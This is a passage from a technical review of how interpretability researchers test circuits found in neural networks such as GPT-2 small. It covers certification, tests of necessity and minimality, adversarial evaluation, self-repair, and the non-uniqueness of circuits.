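In GPT-2 small, certification made EAP-IG circuits smaller without lowering accuracy. The most accurate circuit needed 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% on the indirect-object task, and 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. The certified and uncertified circuits were both 100% accurate on prompts like those used for discovery. Anani and colleagues chose the deletion rate and threshold separately for each task and reported the best setting, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

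The results for images look stronger but are harder to interpret. Circuits for single ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, were 95% accurate with certification and 83% without it, compared with 78% for the full model. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile class. The circuits' higher accuracy may therefore partly reflect a bias towards one answer.

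The certificate also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful or unique. In the OR gate that ACDC handled badly, ACDC would keep the same one of the two heads on every run because it tests them in a fixed order. The vote would be unanimous, although the other head does the same job. If a dataset mixes two mechanisms in stable proportions, the edges of both could receive nearly every vote, so the procedure could certify the merged circuit that Rai, Geva and Yao warn about.

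## Tests of necessity, minimality and uniqueness

A good recovery score does not show whether the model needs the mask (*necessity*), whether every unit in it matters (*minimality*), or whether another mask would work as well (*uniqueness*).

Take a made-up model with two redundant pathways, P and Q. Each is a group of neurons that sends a signal of 3 to a later layer, and that layer caps the total at 3:

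| Neurons left on | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| P and Q | 3 |
| P only | 3 |
| Q only | 3 |
| neither | 0 |

No mask passes every test here. A mask of P alone has a recovery of 1, but it isn't necessary, because Q keeps the logit difference at 3 when we ablate P. A mask of Q alone gets the same results. A mask of both is necessary, since ablating it takes the logit difference to 0, but it isn't minimal, since we can drop either P or Q without lowering recovery.

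One measure of necessity is *completeness*, the share of the behaviour that remains when we ablate the mask itself. Lower is better, and P alone scores 1, the worst result. In *Sparse Transformer*, the 11 neurons that preserved 95% of the probability of "eat" had a completeness of 0.2, so the other neurons could still produce a fifth of the original probability, even in a model built to be sparse.

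### Null hypotheses for a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned these questions into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits made of edges between heads and MLP blocks. Two were the compiled Tracr circuits. Researchers had found the other four by hand: the indirect-object, Greater-Than and docstring circuits, and an *induction* circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (for example, predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs").

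Three of the tests are strict. Each null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the evidence is too weak to reject it:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the full model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
- *Independence.* With the circuit ablated, the model's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the intact model's score.
- *Minimality.* For each edge $e$ in the circuit, removing $e$ changes the score by more than removing a useless edge $u$ does, in over 90% of comparisons:

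$$H_0:\; \Pr\big(\delta(e) > \delta(u)\big) > 0.9$$

Here $\delta$ is the average absolute change in the score. To get useless edges, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the path's edges. They did this 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit and 1,000 times for the others.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, share of "x" tokens | pass | pass | pass |
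| Tracr, list reversal | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes. A pass should also be interpreted with care, since a test with too few prompts rarely rejects anything, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

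The Greater-Than and indirect-object circuits are not minimal. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each, starting with the least important, and could remove about half of the Greater-Than edges and about 20% of the indirect-object edges before the circuits became less faithful. Researchers use both circuits as references for scoring automatic methods, so a method can score lower for leaving out edges that do nothing.

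### Random circuits as controls

The other two tests reverse the burden of proof. Their null hypotheses say that the circuit is nothing special, so a circuit passes if Shi and colleagues can reject them:

- *Sufficiency.* The probability that the circuit is closer to the full model than a random circuit is below 0.9.
- *Partial necessity.* The probability that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit is at most 0.9.

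Each comparison used 100 random circuits, built by joining random paths from input to output. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits that contained 30% of the model's edges, and the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits that contained 90%.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds. A random circuit should match the candidate when it contains all of the candidate's edges, which is much less likely for a large candidate. Geng and colleagues count 24 edges in the docstring circuit and 235 in Greater-Than. If a random circuit keeps each of a model's edges with a probability of 0.9, it contains all 24 docstring edges about 8% of the time, but all 235 Greater-Than edges less than once in a billion tries.

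In the partial necessity test, removing each of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could include its own edges.

When Shi and colleagues tested larger random circuits, they found that ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for Greater-Than and the indirect-object task. This happened when they patched in corrupted activations, but not when they used zeros. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found the same reversal among GPT-2 small's attention heads. Damage doesn't always increase with the amount ablated, so it can't be the only measure of a circuit.

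### The worst prompts

Even a circuit that matches the model on average can fail badly on particular prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in three hand-found circuits. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all million pairs, and measured its KL divergence from the full model:

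| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The averages are already poor. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.6%. One reason is that these tests paired prompts freely, so the corrupted prompt could mention a different object and place as well as different names. Earlier tests of the indirect-object circuit changed only the names. The circuit could also have a good average logit difference in earlier work and a poor average KL divergence here because KL divergence counts changes in the probability of every token the model might output.

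In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the corrupted prompt was the same function definition, which has an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file", although the clean prompt doesn't contain it. On the indirect-object task, many of the worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the dataset has only eight objects, and if two of them are romantic, 44% of all pairs contain at least one by chance, so the ten worst pairs alone are weak evidence for this.

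The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs, it gave the same top answer as the model. Those pairs combine a clean year such as 94, which leaves few valid endings, with a corrupted year of 01, which allows almost any.

A random sample of 1,282 independent pairs is enough to check the tail of the divergence distribution. With 95% confidence, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile. This method can't bound the divergence on the single worst prompt, whatever the sample size.

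### Self-repair

In *self-repair*, other components make up for an ablated one during the same run. The Backup Name Mover Heads are the best-known example. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also cites the "hydra effect" (McGrath and colleagues, 2023), in which another component takes over the function of an important head or layer after it is ablated. Unlike Q in the example above, a backup does little until the main component is ablated.

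Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.0, and a main group of neurons contributes 2.5 of it. When we ablate that group, backup neurons that had contributed nothing add 2.0, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5, to 2.5.

Exact patching therefore gives the main group a score of 0.5 instead of 2.5. A gradient method might still give it 2.5 if the backups respond only to a large drop, because the gradient reflects small changes. Both methods score the backups at about zero because the backups are inactive in the intact model, so the mask will leave them out.

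That mask then does well on the sufficiency test and badly on the necessity test. Keeping only the main group gives 2.5 out of 3.0, a recovery of 0.83 if the fully ablated model scores 0. Ablating the group removes only 17% of the behaviour, which suggests that the group is barely necessary. Researchers can check for self-repair by measuring whether other units contribute more once the group is ablated, and by ablating those units too. In this example, ablating the main group and the backups together lowers the logit difference by the full 2.5.

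Tests of neuron masks usually leave all attention heads active, so the heads can also compensate for ablated neurons. A necessity test may therefore understate what the neurons do in the intact model.

### Fixing the prediction before the ablation

Because other parts of the model can hide or even reverse the effect of an ablation, it helps to decide beforehand what result would count as success. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, calls this kind of check a *closure test*:

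1. Propose a group of heads. Xu clustered heads that tend to focus their attention sharply on the same inputs.
2. Predict the damage. Ablating the group should raise the loss, lower the accuracy, and lower the logit of the right token.
3. Zero the group's outputs, and do the same for five random sets with the same number of heads.

Xu computes a z-score by dividing the gap between the group's effect and the controls' average effect by the controls' standard deviation. To pass, a group needs all three changes to go in the predicted direction and a z-score beyond 1.8 on at least one measure. At most one of the five controls may raise the loss as much as the group does.

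| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Average change for controls | z, loss | z, right token's logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.8 | −2.7 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.1 | −2.1 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.9 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 2.0 | −52.5 | pass |
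| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 | −3.0 | fail |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. The OLMoE row shows that, on the inputs Xu used to find the group, ablating it improved the loss by far more than ablating random heads did. Xu's test rejected the group because the effect was in the wrong direction, although a test based only on effect size would have accepted it.

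Some passes are stronger evidence than others. On the synthetic text, intact OLMo 1B was right only 1% of the time, so the ablation had little accuracy to reduce. The natural-text results are better evidence, since ablating OLMo's ten heads cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. With only five controls, though, a random group would do more damage than all of them one time in six. The z-scores are huge partly because the controls' effects were so similar, as Xu points out.

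Xu attributes the small change in Pythia's loss to redundancy in later layers. The right token's logit fell by 3.00, yet the loss rose by only 0.05, supposedly because other pathways rebuilt most of the output. But the loss on a prompt is

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_t e^{z_t} - z_{\text{right}}$$

so if $z_{\text{right}}$ falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of other likely tokens must have dropped by a similar amount. Lowering every logit equally changes no probability at all, so most of that drop may have had no effect on the model's behaviour. OLMoE shows the same problem, because there the right token's logit fell by 1.52 while the loss improved. Xu recommends the right token's logit as a more reliable measure than the loss, but a logit difference would be safer, since equal shifts cancel. Pythia's accuracy did drop from 27.9% to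 21.1%, so the nine heads do matter.

### Faithful circuits that hardly overlap

Even a necessary circuit might not be the only one. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for alternatives by training a mask over edges, with everything outside it set to zero. After finding one circuit, $R$, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\text{overlap penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

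Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, $l_e$ is the trainable number for edge $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the loss rewards accuracy, small size, and poor performance when the circuit is removed.

One circuit for the indirect-object task had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would overlap by about 1.9%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and the circuits were at least 91% accurate.

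Chen and colleagues' own removal test casts doubt on their conclusion that several separate mechanisms support each task while the model runs normally. If the two circuits were redundant pathways like P and Q, the second would still do the task after the first was removed. With the first circuit's edges removed, the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet it preferred the right name on only 46.2% of prompts, which is about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or edges outside both circuits disrupt the second one. In both cases, the second circuit does not work as a spare in the nearly intact model.

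Repeating the search 20 times with the overlap penalty gave circuits averaging 929 edges, with only 11 edges common to all of them. Those 11 edges look a lot like a common core, because they were over 90% accurate on their own and 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all. Chen and colleagues, however, take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

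### Three edges that get the right answer

Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit with three of those 11 edges, and it was 86.7% accurate. The circuit runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), and finally to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classed L10H7 as a Negative Name Mover Head, which makes a name it attends to less likely. This suggests how such a small circuit can work. With its other inputs zeroed, the head can't distinguish between positions and should attend to all of them about equally. It would then suppress the repeated name more than the name that occurs once. That gives the right answer by counting names, which is not how the hand-found circuit does the task. If this is right, the three edges are sufficient in the ablated model but don't explain what the intact model does.

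Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. Testing one edge at a time would have missed this interaction. The result is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so cutting one link should already stop the signal. The damage from the second cut must therefore come through some other route.

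Whether the three edges are necessary depends on how broadly we define the task. Chen and colleagues excluded these edges from the search and found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole indirect-object task. But when they searched separately on each of the two name orders, still excluding the edges, they found sparse circuits that worked well.

### How strict the test is

The number of alternatives also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times with two training targets. The lowest overlap between two indirect-object circuits was 0.064 when the circuits were trained only to get the task right, and 0.340 when they were trained to match the model's whole output distribution, using KL divergence. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC, which uses KL divergence too, with the heads in shuffled orders. The resulting circuits had an average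 of 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why so many circuits can meet an accuracy target. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. Three edges that add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then have the same total as two others that add 0.6 and 0.4. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of edges, so many different subsets must have nearly equal totals, and small differences don't change which name has the higher logit. The proof assumes that effects are roughly linear. It shows that circuits with little overlap can pass the test, but not that the model uses each of them as a separate mechanism.

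When several circuits pass, the one with the best faithfulness score may not be the best circuit. Geng and colleagues found that these scores misranked some pairs of circuits. In one InterpBench model, scores from zero ablation always ranked the known circuit above altered versions of it, but misranked 18.2% of the pairs in which both circuits were altered.

### Ties and baselines in overlap figures

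Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on how researchers compute their overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs. They compared a dense model with one in which training had set 75% of the weights to zero.

Sheng and Fu measured how many attention heads the models' circuits shared, but the result depended heavily on how ties were broken. They counted each head's connections in the circuit and compared the top ten heads in each model. Many heads had equal counts. The average overlap was 0.666 when the code broke ties by head number and 0.028 when it broke them at random, with the same circuits and scores.

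Suppose 50 heads tie for first place in each model, and the code takes the ten with the lowest indices. If heads 1 to 10 are among the tied heads in both models, the overlap is 1, even if the other 40 tied heads in one model are all different from those in the other.

Sheng and Fu also grouped connections by layer and by the kinds of component they join, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The overlap between the two models was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline that favoured high-scoring groups. High overlaps also need a baseline. Repeated extraction from the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.

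Low overlap between two separately trained models is not surprising in itself, because the same function can end up in a different head in each model. Some coarser findings were stable. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, and the same preparation led to larger circuits in repeated extractions.

Ties in neuron masks are most likely with consensus rules, since many neurons can appear on the same number of prompts. A researcher who trims such a mask to a fixed size needs to report how the code chooses among tied neurons.

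### What a non-unique circuit is good for

Chen and colleagues accept that a circuit can support predictions and interventions without being the only one. They call each circuit they found a valid realisation among many, and object only to describing any of them as *the* mechanism.

Sheng and Fu ran a test of this kind on circuits that include MLP neurons. Some of their proofs needed one rule and others needed several. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu ablated the units that appeared in the circuit for a multi-rule proof but in none of the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the five multi-rule tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or above. The circuits were therefore useful for predicting which ability would suffer, though much more so for some tasks than for others.

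In another analysis, they scored individual weights. The top heads in the two models overlapped about as much as chance would predict, but ablating the highest-scoring weights still did more damage than ablating matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases. Results can differ on which parts belong in a circuit even when each set of parts has a real effect.

Uniqueness matters more for deleting an ability than for steering the model. In the example with two pathways, someone who knows only about P can still steer the model by setting P's signal to −3, which cancels Q's and brings the logit difference down to 0. Ablating P alone changes nothing, so deleting the ability requires finding Q as well.
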